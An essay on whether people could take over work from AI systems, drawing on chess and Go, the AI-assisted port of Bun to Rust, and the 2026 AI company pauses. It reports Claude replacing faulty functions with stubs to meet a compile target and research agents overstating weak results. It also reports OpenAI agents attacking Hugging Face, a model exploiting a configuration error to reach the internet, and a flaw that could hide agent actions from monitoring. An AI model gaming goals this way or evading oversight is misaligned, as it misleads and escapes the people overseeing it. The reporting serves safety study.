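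The inherited code seemed to affect what people did next. Of those who extended AI-assisted code, 55 per cent made an already complicated part of the program more complicated, compared with 31 per cent of the others. Many added another condition to an existing chain of conditions. The people who extended unassisted code more often passed around loose numbers and pieces of text that would have been clearer in a structured form (26 per cent against 8).

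This result may not fully carry over to a general AI, because none of the participants in the experiment, which took place in late 2024, handed the whole task to an AI. A person steered the work and decided what to submit, so someone had already considered the code before the successor saw it. The tasks also took hours, whereas harm to a program may build up over months. Borg and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool. Those projects produced code faster, but the code became more complex and automatic checks raised many more warnings.

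The developer who used the AI may also be a poor judge of the result. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), the published plan for the experiment, cites a study of 47 people by Perry and colleagues, in which those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

The second phase of the experiment could also help developers build an AI whose work is easier to take over. The skill-compatible chess engines could learn to suit a weaker partner because the researchers could score the team's results. Training an AI in that way requires a score, which a software company could get by regularly giving people a sample of the AI's code they have never seen, asking them to make a small change, and measuring their time and error rate.

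### Research that only experts can judge

No automated test can establish whether a research project asked a worthwhile question or chose a sensible way to answer it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on expert judgement instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

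Both rejected the agents' work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, so their programs ran. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Each agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

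Someone who took over one of these projects would have inherited working programs and a line of research that was probably not worth continuing. Seeing that the programs worked, that person could easily have misjudged the research. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask anyone to continue the agents' work, so it is unclear how much of it a person could have saved.

The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own AI review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is mildly encouraging for people taking over from AI, since an AI that cannot repair a project may still help them see what is wrong with it.

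The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Even without such biases, experts disagree a lot about research. Kirgis and colleagues write that in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepts a quarter of the submissions, each accepts about 12.5 per cent of the submissions that the other rejects, which is about half of everything it accepts.

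Disagreement on that scale would matter more for borderline work than for work as poor as the agents' papers, which both reviewers were confident in judging. The reviewers had also spent months on exactly the question the agents had studied. But a company that has left its purchasing to an AI for two years may have no one with comparable knowledge.

### The port of Bun

The most ambitious public example of AI-built software that people may have to maintain is Bun, a free program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. The AI company Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to port the program from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of Claude worked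 at a time and that the port took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

Bun already had a test suite that made more than a million checks, and it worked on both versions because it was written in a third language. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms, and says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that critics claimed someone had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, which would be compatible with Sumner's statement.

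During the port, Claude met one of Sumner's targets without serving its purpose. He wanted every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude achieved this partly by replacing faulty functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. Sumner was watching the process and changed the instructions, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours. Someone who took over later could not have discovered the problem just by checking that the code compiled.

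The port passed all the tests but still had new faults. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left a temporary value in the code that stores file names, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

Sumner did try to keep the code manageable for people. He asked for a close translation instead of the code a Rust programmer would naturally write, and says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the new one. As in the fourth lesson, this had a drawback. About 4 per cent of the Rust code sits in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee that memory is used correctly. Some of these would be necessary anyway because Bun depends on older libraries, but Sumner expects the share to fall as his team moves away from the close translation. The similarity also helps only people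 who knew the old code. Bun was looking for engineers with more than five years' experience of Rust, C and C++, according to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*, and they would presumably gain less from it.

Later reports on Bun's upkeep are mixed. Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. On 20 August, Bun (2026) reported that version 1.4, its first stable release in Rust, fixed more than 2,900 issues and passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program Bun aims to replace. On 10 October, Sumner (2026) announced another 166 fixes and several new features in *Bun v1.4.3*. Bun would be unlikely to keep improving this way if nobody could maintain it.

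Piirainen, a developer who had used Bun for years, describes the weeks before version 1.4 very differently in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Piirainen lists repeated missed release dates, the longest gap between stable releases since 2022, and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Over the previous month, one bot had made 15,800 changes to the code, another 1,600, and Sumner 790, about 4 per cent of the three accounts' total. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most proposals now come from "Claude prompting Claude".

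These figures are hard to interpret without an agreed measure of success. Thousands of fixes could mean careful maintenance or a program full of faults, and the 2,900 include faults that predate the port. Thousands of waiting proposals could mean that the maintainers have lost control, or only that bots can produce proposals easily. The commentators also have interests at stake. Sumner works for Anthropic, and one of his best-known critics created the language that Bun abandoned. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, directs much of his criticism at the quality of Sumner's engineering before the port. If he is right, people caused some of the difficulty of maintaining Bun.

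Bun is therefore not yet an example of human fallback, because Claude still helps maintain it. The reports show that people working with Claude can maintain what it built, but not that people could do so alone. The team could find out by choosing ten faults that exist in both the last Zig version and the Rust version, and asking engineers unfamiliar with either version to fix them in each without AI. If the fixes took much longer in the Rust version, the port would have made takeover harder, however well the Rust version runs.

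### Is software easier to take over than a chess position?

Mistakes are in some ways easier to catch and undo in software than in chess. A Rust compiler rejects many errors before the program runs, while a chess player gets no warning of a losing move. Developers can rerun the tests after each correction, and they can use the version history, a record of every saved change, to return to an earlier version of the code.

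The history also helps them find faults. Bun's port consisted of 6,502 saved changes, not counting those that only combined other people's work. If one of these changes introduced a fault, a developer could find it by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the cause, and repeating. This would take at most 13 checks, since 2¹³ is 8,192. But it works only if there is a test that separates good versions from bad ones and the versions in between run. Early in the port none of the new code worked, so a search could narrow the cause to a long series of changes and get no further.

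An older program that people trust can serve as the measure when nobody can write down everything a new one should do. Version 1.4.3 of Bun includes a copy of an existing tool that finds a common kind of programming error. The copy passed all 51,210 official checks, but Sumner did not consider those sufficient. His team also deliberately misconfigured 72 real projects and compared the two tools' error messages line by line. A company that switches off its purchasing AI could make similar comparisons if it had kept one product line under the old system.

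AI can also make technical decisions easier to reverse. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who concluded from the port that Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two. That is reassuring as long as an AI is available to do the work. If people have to take over because they no longer trust the AI, changing languages would take the three engineers and the year of work that Sumner estimated.

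Much of the other work a general AI might do has no compiler, no set of a million checks and no version history. Like programmers, the directors could still decide what a good result would be before the AI starts. They might write down that the company needs at least two weeks' stock and that no supplier should provide more than 30 per cent of any part. This would force them to settle some of their disagreements early. If they also kept a few of their measures out of the AI's instructions and rewards, the AI would have no reason to improve those figures artificially, so the people who take over from it could learn more from them about the state of the company.

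## What changes when mistakes are costly and cannot be replayed?

Even a company that has decided what a good result would be may get only one chance to achieve it after its staff take over from an AI. Losing a game of chess does little harm, so players can learn from thousands of games and begin each one no worse off for having lost the last. An operator who takes over a chemical plant from a failed controller may never have handled such an emergency before, and if the reactor explodes, the operator can't try again.

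### When experience teaches the right lessons

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) compares the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they later use it. It calls a learning environment "kind" if the two match apart from random variation, and "wicked" if they differ systematically. A wicked example is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was known for detecting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues before predicting the disease, and he was always right because his hands were spreading it, so each new case seemed to confirm a worthless method.

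Missing information can also make an environment wicked. A manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never learns how the others would have performed. Similarly, a plant operator who turns on the emergency cooling whenever a certain alarm sounds never learns how many of those alarms were false. More years of the same experience would not give either of them the missing information.

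When mistakes are serious, people also tend to stop experimenting. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option that once turned out badly and so never discover whether the bad result was typical. Suppose a restart procedure works nine times in ten. One in ten operators will see it fail on their first try, and if the plant loses a week's output as a result, they may never use it again. A chess player who loses with a sound opening can try it again the same evening.

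*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer reliable signs of what is likely to happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Outcomes need not be certain. Poker qualifies because good bets make money over many hands, even though some of them lose. Kahneman and Klein's agreement carries some weight because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had spent much of his studying skilled experts such as firefighters.

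By these standards, chess, Go and routine plant work are good places to develop intuition, while rare emergencies are poor ones.

| Task | Reliable signs | Practice | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing chess or Go | Yes, the whole board is visible and the rules are fixed | Thousands of games | A clear result, and an engine can score every move |
| Running a plant at its usual settings | Mostly, through instruments | Daily | Quick for temperature and pressure, slow for corrosion |
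| Handling a rare plant emergency | Sometimes, but sensors may have failed | Perhaps none before the real event | Clear after a disaster, but a good result may be luck |

If a particular emergency has a 1 per cent chance of occurring at a plant each year, an operator who works there for 30 years has only a 26 per cent chance of ever seeing it. Years of routine work don't necessarily prepare people for such an event. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding has unexpected damage. They may have excellent intuition about ordinary fires, but they have had no opportunity to learn how this building will behave.

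Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never meets a truly new challenge. This may be less true when a player takes over from an engine in a position unlike any that people reach on their own. Chess is a kind environment for learning to play the game, but it would be one for learning to take over only if players practiced such takeovers.

An operator's confidence does not reliably show whether they have had the right practice. According to Kahneman and Klein, people often feel sure because the evidence fits together well, even when it is scant or poor. An operator might be certain of a diagnosis because three instruments agree, even though all three depend on the same faulty sensor.

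High stakes may make people more careful, though. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists tend to refuse to judge matters outside their competence, perhaps partly because they face personal risks if they are wrong. Plant operators might therefore be quicker than chess players to admit that they don't understand a situation. But they need an alternative to acting on their best guess, such as a colleague to ask or a way to shut the plant down.

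### What simulators can restore

Operators can repeat an emergency many times in a simulator without damaging anything. Hogarth and colleagues report an experiment by Hogarth and Soyer in which people experienced the outcomes of a random process one after another before judging its probabilities. The participants were quite accurate on problems that people usually get wrong. This is good evidence that simulated experience can correct faulty judgement, but the participants were estimating probabilities, not controlling equipment under pressure.

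A simulator can also solve the alarm problem. An instructor can run the same alarm 20 times, sometimes with a real fault and sometimes without. The trainee can then leave the cooling off and see what happens, which nobody would allow at a real plant.

Simulators help less with emergencies that nobody has thought of, because trainees practise only what the designers and instructors include. Airlines already trained pilots in simulators when Air France 447 crashed in 2009, but investigators listed a lack of training in manual flight at high altitude among the causes. The accident shows that a training programme can omit something important, but not how much practising the right emergency in a simulator would have helped that crew.

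How closely the simulator matches the real system also matters. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, notes that simulation results depend on how accurate the model is and whether its assumptions hold. At the chemical plant, operators using a simulator built before the company installed the controller would practise at the old temperature and with the old coolant reserve. They might become very good at handling conditions the plant no longer has, which would make the simulator a wicked environment in Hogarth and colleagues' sense. Engineers could avoid some of this by copying the plant's current settings into the simulator every week and starting each exercise from there, but the simulator would still leave out problems they didn't know about, such as a deposit in a cooling pipe.

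Two other differences are hard to remove. Trainees in a simulator expect something to go wrong, but operators on an ordinary night shift don't, and neither did the crew of flight 447. Unannounced drills could reproduce some of that surprise. Trainees also know they can't hurt anyone, so they may try bold solutions they would be afraid to use at a real plant, or stay calm when they would otherwise panic.

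Companies can supplement simulators with a premortem, a cheaper exercise that Klein devised. Members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously and spend two minutes writing down the reasons. Kahneman and Klein say people produce more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. A plant's staff could do this for a takeover from the controller and add the failures they think of to the simulator. They still wouldn't get feedback on whether they had thought of the right ones.

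In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019) urges fellow engineers to build kind systems. For a plant with a learned controller, this could mean letting operators run part of the process by hand every month at the controller's settings, while the controller is still available to correct them. The operators would learn from the real plant, but only in conditions safe enough for the exercise.

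### How small risks add up

Practice reduces mistakes but rarely eliminates them, and outside games a single mistake can end everything. Suppose each decision carries a 1 per cent chance of a failure that nobody can reverse, and the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding such a failure over n decisions is

chance of survival = 0.99ⁿ

If each decision carries an independent 1 per cent risk of an irrecoverable mistake, an operator has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten decisions and a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 100 decisions, the operator would need to cut the risk to about 0.01 per cent per decision.

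The average quality of decisions can be very misleading here. Suppose a perfect decision at an industrial plant produces one unit of output. A cautious operator produces 0.98 units with every decision and never damages the plant. A brilliant operator produces a full unit 99% of the time but destroys the plant the other 1%. If the plant could be reset after each failure, like a chessboard, the brilliant operator would average 99 units over 100 decisions and the cautious one 98. Because a real plant stays destroyed, the brilliant operator's expected output is only about 63 units. Over 1,000 decisions, the cautious operator would produce 980 units, while the brilliant operator's expected output would still be less than 99.

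The chess experiments with skill-compatible engines measured the juniors' average loss of win probability per move. That is reasonable for chess, because a bad move can lose only one game. If developers trained a plant controller to minimise its successors' average loss of output, they might get a plant that is easy to run on most days but occasionally has an explosion. They would also have to give enough weight to the chance of irreversible failure, even if this slightly reduced output on every other day.

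Measuring such a small chance takes a lot of data. Even 30,000 decisions without a disaster would only just establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk was below one in 10,000 per decision. Chess researchers can easily collect that many moves. A plant could collect that many decisions only in a simulator, where the result depends on whether simulated disasters occur as often as real ones would.

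The 37 per cent figure assumes that the risks are independent. If all 100 decisions are safe unless the cooling pipe is blocked, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is, the operator has a 99 per cent chance of surviving all of them. Operators can also become safer by learning from near misses, but they may become less safe as they get tired or as reserves run down, so it isn't clear whether the calculation overstates or understates the risk.

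High stakes also complicate the fifth lesson, that a weaker successor has most to lose in favourable situations. A chess player in a bad position has little left to lose, but an operator whose reactor is damaged beyond repair has a great deal to lose if they can still prevent a release of toxic gas.

### When stopping is an option

Work outside games is often more forgiving in one respect, because people can delay a decision. A chess player must move even when every legal move makes the position worse. A Go player may pass, but the opponent can then play another stone. A plant operator who is unsure what to do can often slow the process down or stop it.

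Shutting the plant down can be much less risky than keeping it running. If each decision carries a 1 per cent chance of irreversible failure, an operator who needs five decisions to shut the plant down has a 95 per cent chance of reaching a safe state. An operator who has to keep it running for 100 decisions has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. An AI may therefore help its successor more by leaving a short, simple route to a safe state than by leaving the plant easy to run.

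A plant may still need cooling after it shuts down. In a nuclear reactor, an emergency shutdown stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, initially at roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the full rate. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 200 megawatts, which the cooling system must remove. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically after the earthquake, but they melted down after a tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling. Material already in the chemical plant's reactor may also keep giving off heat after an operator closes the feed. A controller that has run down the coolant reserve has therefore made shutdown more dangerous and left less margin for normal operation.

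Some robots are safer to stop than others. A factory arm bolted to the floor and carrying nothing can usually just stop. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, holding a load or touching something. A robot helping a patient out of bed, for example, may need to lower the patient before it switches off. Stopping may also leave a lot to repair. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a failure can damage an object or leave a robot unable to continue its original plan.

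Nobody can pause a power grid in this way, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. If the AI that balances a grid fails, operators may cut off some customers to keep the rest supplied. This limits the damage, but the customers without power may include people who depend on medical equipment at home. A complete blackout is not a safe state, and restarting the grid is difficult because many power stations need outside electricity to start.

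An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. The crew can hold a steady course while they work out what is wrong, which is roughly what most crews that lost their airspeed readings did, but eventually they have to land. When there is no safe state to stop in, the chess lessons about narrow and unfamiliar positions apply with fewer reservations, because the person taking over has to continue from the position they find.

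Many organisations are somewhere between these extremes. The company with four days' stock can stop its purchasing AI on Monday without harm, but it will run out of parts by Friday. Its safe state lasts four days, and finding new suppliers takes ten weeks. Anyone checking whether a system has a safe state should also check how long that state lasts and whether people could rebuild a working process in that time.

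### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026. Anthropic released its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the US government banned foreign nationals from accessing them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

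The suspension was abrupt, but it barely tested whether people could take over from AI. Few users can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic disables all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 model access* reported that Anthropic's other models stayed available, so users who needed a replacement could choose another AI. The suspension would have been a much harder test for a company that had relied on Fable 5 for two years and distrusted every other model as well.

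When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic added stricter filters for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. The filters also catch some harmless programming work, so Opus 4.8 may have to continue from code that Fable 5 wrote, much as the weak chess program Maia had to continue from Leela's positions. Anthropic would be well placed to measure how often Opus 4.8 fails after such a switch, compared with tasks it handles from the beginning.

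InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who called Fable 5 and Mythos 5 conditional infrastructure. He warned that buying access through several cloud providers does not protect a business when a government restricts the model's developer. Any backup that depends on the thing that failed has the same weakness.

OpenAI's first pause followed the July incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also stopped its most advanced models from running on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access.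 It soon restored a more limited form of code execution, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it described these measures on 18 August, a significant amount of work was still on hold, including its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that customers could still use its products.

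Even this partial stop was expensive. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company under pressure from competitors might therefore stop too late or restart too soon, even if stopping is technically easy.

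One of OpenAI's new rules partly addresses this. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that something is wrong. But OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity, so an agent could continue for up to an hour even if everyone meets these targets.

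In September, OpenAI stopped training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also halted evaluation of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

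OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had barred internet access during training and used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found several, along with a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many programs use, including Bun. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses at OpenAI, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

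Neither OpenAI's August account nor these reports of the September pause describe people taking over work that the models had been doing. Staff decided what could restart and repaired the security of the research systems, with AI agents doing some of the testing. The pauses mostly stopped the development of new AI, which can be delayed for 11 days without physical harm. They are good evidence that an AI company can stop and restart some of its most advanced work, but little evidence of whether people could run a factory or a purchasing department after switching off an AI.

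OpenAI's internal technical support might be a better test. Help Net Security reports that AI agents now do some of the troubleshooting that support teams used to do, and that staff use the human-run channels less. During a future pause, OpenAI could measure how many problems those teams solve without AI and how long each takes, then compare the results with figures from before it introduced the agents.

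## Would people have the study time and practice that players have?

Professional Go players have been able to study superhuman engines since 2017, and they have become better players. This is the best evidence for the third lesson, that people improve by studying a stronger system. But these players study for years, the rules of Go stay the same, and they must play without help in contests. Staff whose company relies on a general AI might have little time to study what it does and little practice at doing the work themselves.

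### What Go players gained from engines

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used the Go engine Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games played from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals. In February 2017, Leela became the first publicly available Go engine to surpass the best professionals.

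For each move, the researchers compared the win probability after the player's choice with that after the engine's best move. Before Leela's release, the professionals' opening moves fell short by an average of 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the shortfall was 0.756 points smaller, a reduction of about 30 per cent. Each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the improvement adds up to roughly 11 points of win probability by the end of the opening. The professionals also made a third fewer moves that lowered their win probability by ten points or more.

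Studying engines probably caused much of this improvement. The professionals' moves matched the engine's suggestions more often after the release. Crazy Stone, an earlier program far weaker than the professionals, brought no improvement when it came out in 2015. Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. But everyone could use the new engines, so Choi and colleagues had no group without them for comparison. They also had no records of how much anyone studied.

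Professional Go players improved gradually. Their estimated gain was about 0.22 points per move in the first full quarter after Leela's release and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. At that rate, they needed more than a year to reach the average gain of 0.756 points.

Professionals at all levels improved, the weaker ones somewhat more than the strongest. Choi and colleagues contrast this with Gaessler and Piezunka's finding that chess computers from the 1970s to the 1990s helped only players who were weaker than the machines. The improvement at all levels is encouraging for people who may have to take over from a general AI, because it suggests that even a company's best staff might learn something from the AI.

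Younger players gained more than older ones, perhaps because they were more willing to use engines. If the same is true at a chemical plant, older operators, who remember running the reactor by hand, may learn the least from the controller that replaced them.

### Did players learn moves or how to continue?

A person who takes over from an AI needs to know how to continue from wherever it stopped, and the Go results are less encouraging about that. Professionals improved most in the opening, and the effect shrank as Choi and colleagues included later moves. For players under 27, the gain beyond that of older players was 0.203 points per move over moves 1 to 30, but only 0.050 over moves 1 to 180. On simple averaging, the extra gain over moves 31 to 180 was

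(180 × 0.050 − 30 × 0.203) / 150 ≈ 0.02

points per move, a tenth of the figure for the opening. This is a rough estimate, because some games end before move 180 and the two gains come from separate statistical models. It also measures only how much more the younger players gained, and the older ones may have improved in the middle of the game too.

Choi and colleagues suggest that uncertainty explains the difference. Early in a game the board is almost empty, and players can't work out the consequences of every possible move, so they used to rely on convention. They can learn the most from an engine at this stage. Later, with more stones on the board, they could already judge moves fairly well without one.

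Another explanation is that players mainly learned particular moves. Every game starts from the same empty board, so a professional can look up the engine's choice at home and play it in the next contest. By move 100 the position is almost certainly new, and the player has to work out what to do. Players' agreement with the engine fits this explanation. Compared with older players, younger players increased the share of their moves that matched the engine's first choice by 3.1 percentage points, but the share that matched any of its top five by only 1.8 points. Players who had become better judges of a position might just as easily have chosen the engine's second or third suggestion.

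If uncertainty is the right explanation, studying a controller could help operators most when they take over in confusing situations, where they most need help. But if players mostly learned moves, studying will help operators only in situations they have already seen the controller handle.

Some evidence suggests that players learned more than moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played from 1950 to 2021, all within the first 60 moves of a game. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of public engines in 2017.

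Players also began to depart earlier in the game from sequences that had been played before. Before the engines arrived, these departures tended to be poor moves, with the first new move of a game scoring 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' index of quality. Afterwards, it scored only about 0.09 points lower.

Shin and colleagues tested whether memory alone could explain the improvement. They found that players had also improved on the 60 per cent of moves that differed from the engine's best choice. Moves 21 to 50 had improved too, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier sequence. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the engine's recommendations.

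These tests rule out players only reciting whole sequences, but they are weaker evidence against players remembering positions in part of the board. Go players often fight over one corner at a time, and a professional may recognise a corner from study even when the rest of the board is new. A good reply to an opponent's mistake could also come from memory, because players can use an engine to learn how to answer common mistakes.

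Researchers have also tried to teach an engine's ideas directly. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions. This suggests experts can learn something more general than a list of moves from an engine, but with four people and no comparison group, some of the improvement could have come from practice or chance.

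Neither Go study had people continue from positions an engine had reached. The Pair Go game, in which two professionals hesitated over AlphaGo's moves, took place only three months after Leela's release. Professionals who have now studied engines for years might hesitate less.

### What made it possible to study

Go players had excellent conditions for learning from a machine. The engines were free, whereas the first commercial chess computer cost $200 in 1977, or about $1,000 in today's money. According to Choi and colleagues, a Go engine typically suggests three to five moves, gives the win probability for each, and shows the five to ten moves likely to follow. A player can also try a different move and immediately see how the engine would respond.

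Operators at the chemical plant might get the same kind of help if the controller could display the result it expects from each valve setting. But they couldn't check its predictions as easily, because trying a bad setting on the real reactor could be dangerous. Staff at a company run by a general AI could ask it why it chose a supplier, but the explanation might be wrong, and they would find it hard to compare that supplier with one the company never used.

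Go players also had a strong reason to learn. The rules of professional contests forbid engines and all other tools, so players win more often by studying carefully and gain little from only copying an engine at home. The winner of the Ing Cup, held every four years, receives $400,000. The ban also keeps professionals practising the whole game without help, however strong engines become.

A company's purchasing staff have no such reason to study if their AI is always available. Their employer pays them for the result, and the quickest way to get a good result may be to accept what the AI suggests. If the AI places all the orders itself, they don't even have to do that. They may have plenty of time to study its decisions, but nobody will notice whether they do until the AI fails.

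What people learn from a general AI may also go out of date faster. The models that researchers test already change quickly. Among experiments published in 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues) used OpenAI's GPT-5, a study of board games used GPT-5.5, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their research projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

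Go engines changed quickly too. Leela Zero replaced Leela within months, and professionals later moved on to others such as KataGo. Most of what a player learned from Leela Zero stayed useful, though, because the rules of Go did not change and the same moves were still good. But if a new purchasing AI reorganises the company's contracts, knowing why the old one chose its suppliers may no longer help.

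Suppose it takes staff six months to learn how an AI runs their department, and each new model reorganises the work so much that they have to start again. If the company replaces the model every two years, the staff understand the current arrangements three quarters of the time. If it replaces the model every year, that falls to half, and if it replaces the model every six months, they never catch up. The company could reduce the relearning by making each new model keep the old procedures, but it would lose some of the benefit of the new model.

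A general AI also does more kinds of work than any one person could study, whereas a Go professional can spend a whole career on one game. If an AI does 40 kinds of work, and staff need 50 hours a year to stay familiar with each, the company needs 2,000 hours of study a year, more than one full-time job. A large company could easily assign enough staff, but the knowledge would be spread across many people, who would have to coordinate after taking over from the AI.

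### What happens when the help disappears

Evidence from Go shows what people can learn from an AI when they must do the task themselves afterwards. In several recent experiments, people instead used an AI during a task and then lost access to it, which is closer to what happens when someone switches off a general AI.

Liu and colleagues ran three such experiments with people they recruited online. In the first, participants solved 15 problems with fractions. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12, with the solutions already loaded so that participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". They then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had to solve the last three problems alone. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension.

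| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved without earlier AI help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped without earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass this test without being able to do fractions. As a result, 97 per cent of the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 74 per cent of the others. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI appeared and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap fell to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

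In all three experiments, people who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems once it was gone than people who had worked without it. The AI may not have damaged an ability they already had, because the others had just had more practice solving such problems alone. The cause makes little difference to a company if its staff are worse at the job either way, but it does affect the remedy. If staff only lack practice, a few sessions without the AI might be enough.

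How people used the AI also seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers went on to solve 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for those who had not used it. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

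Participants used the AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a day or grow over years. Participants also lost nothing by skipping a problem, and an operator at a dangerous plant would probably try harder than they did.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people a longer task and charged them for AI help. Participants used five logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could ask an AI for help, then alone again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object and used up some of the points that earned participants a bonus. The researchers randomly assigned people to have no AI, cheap help or more expensive help.

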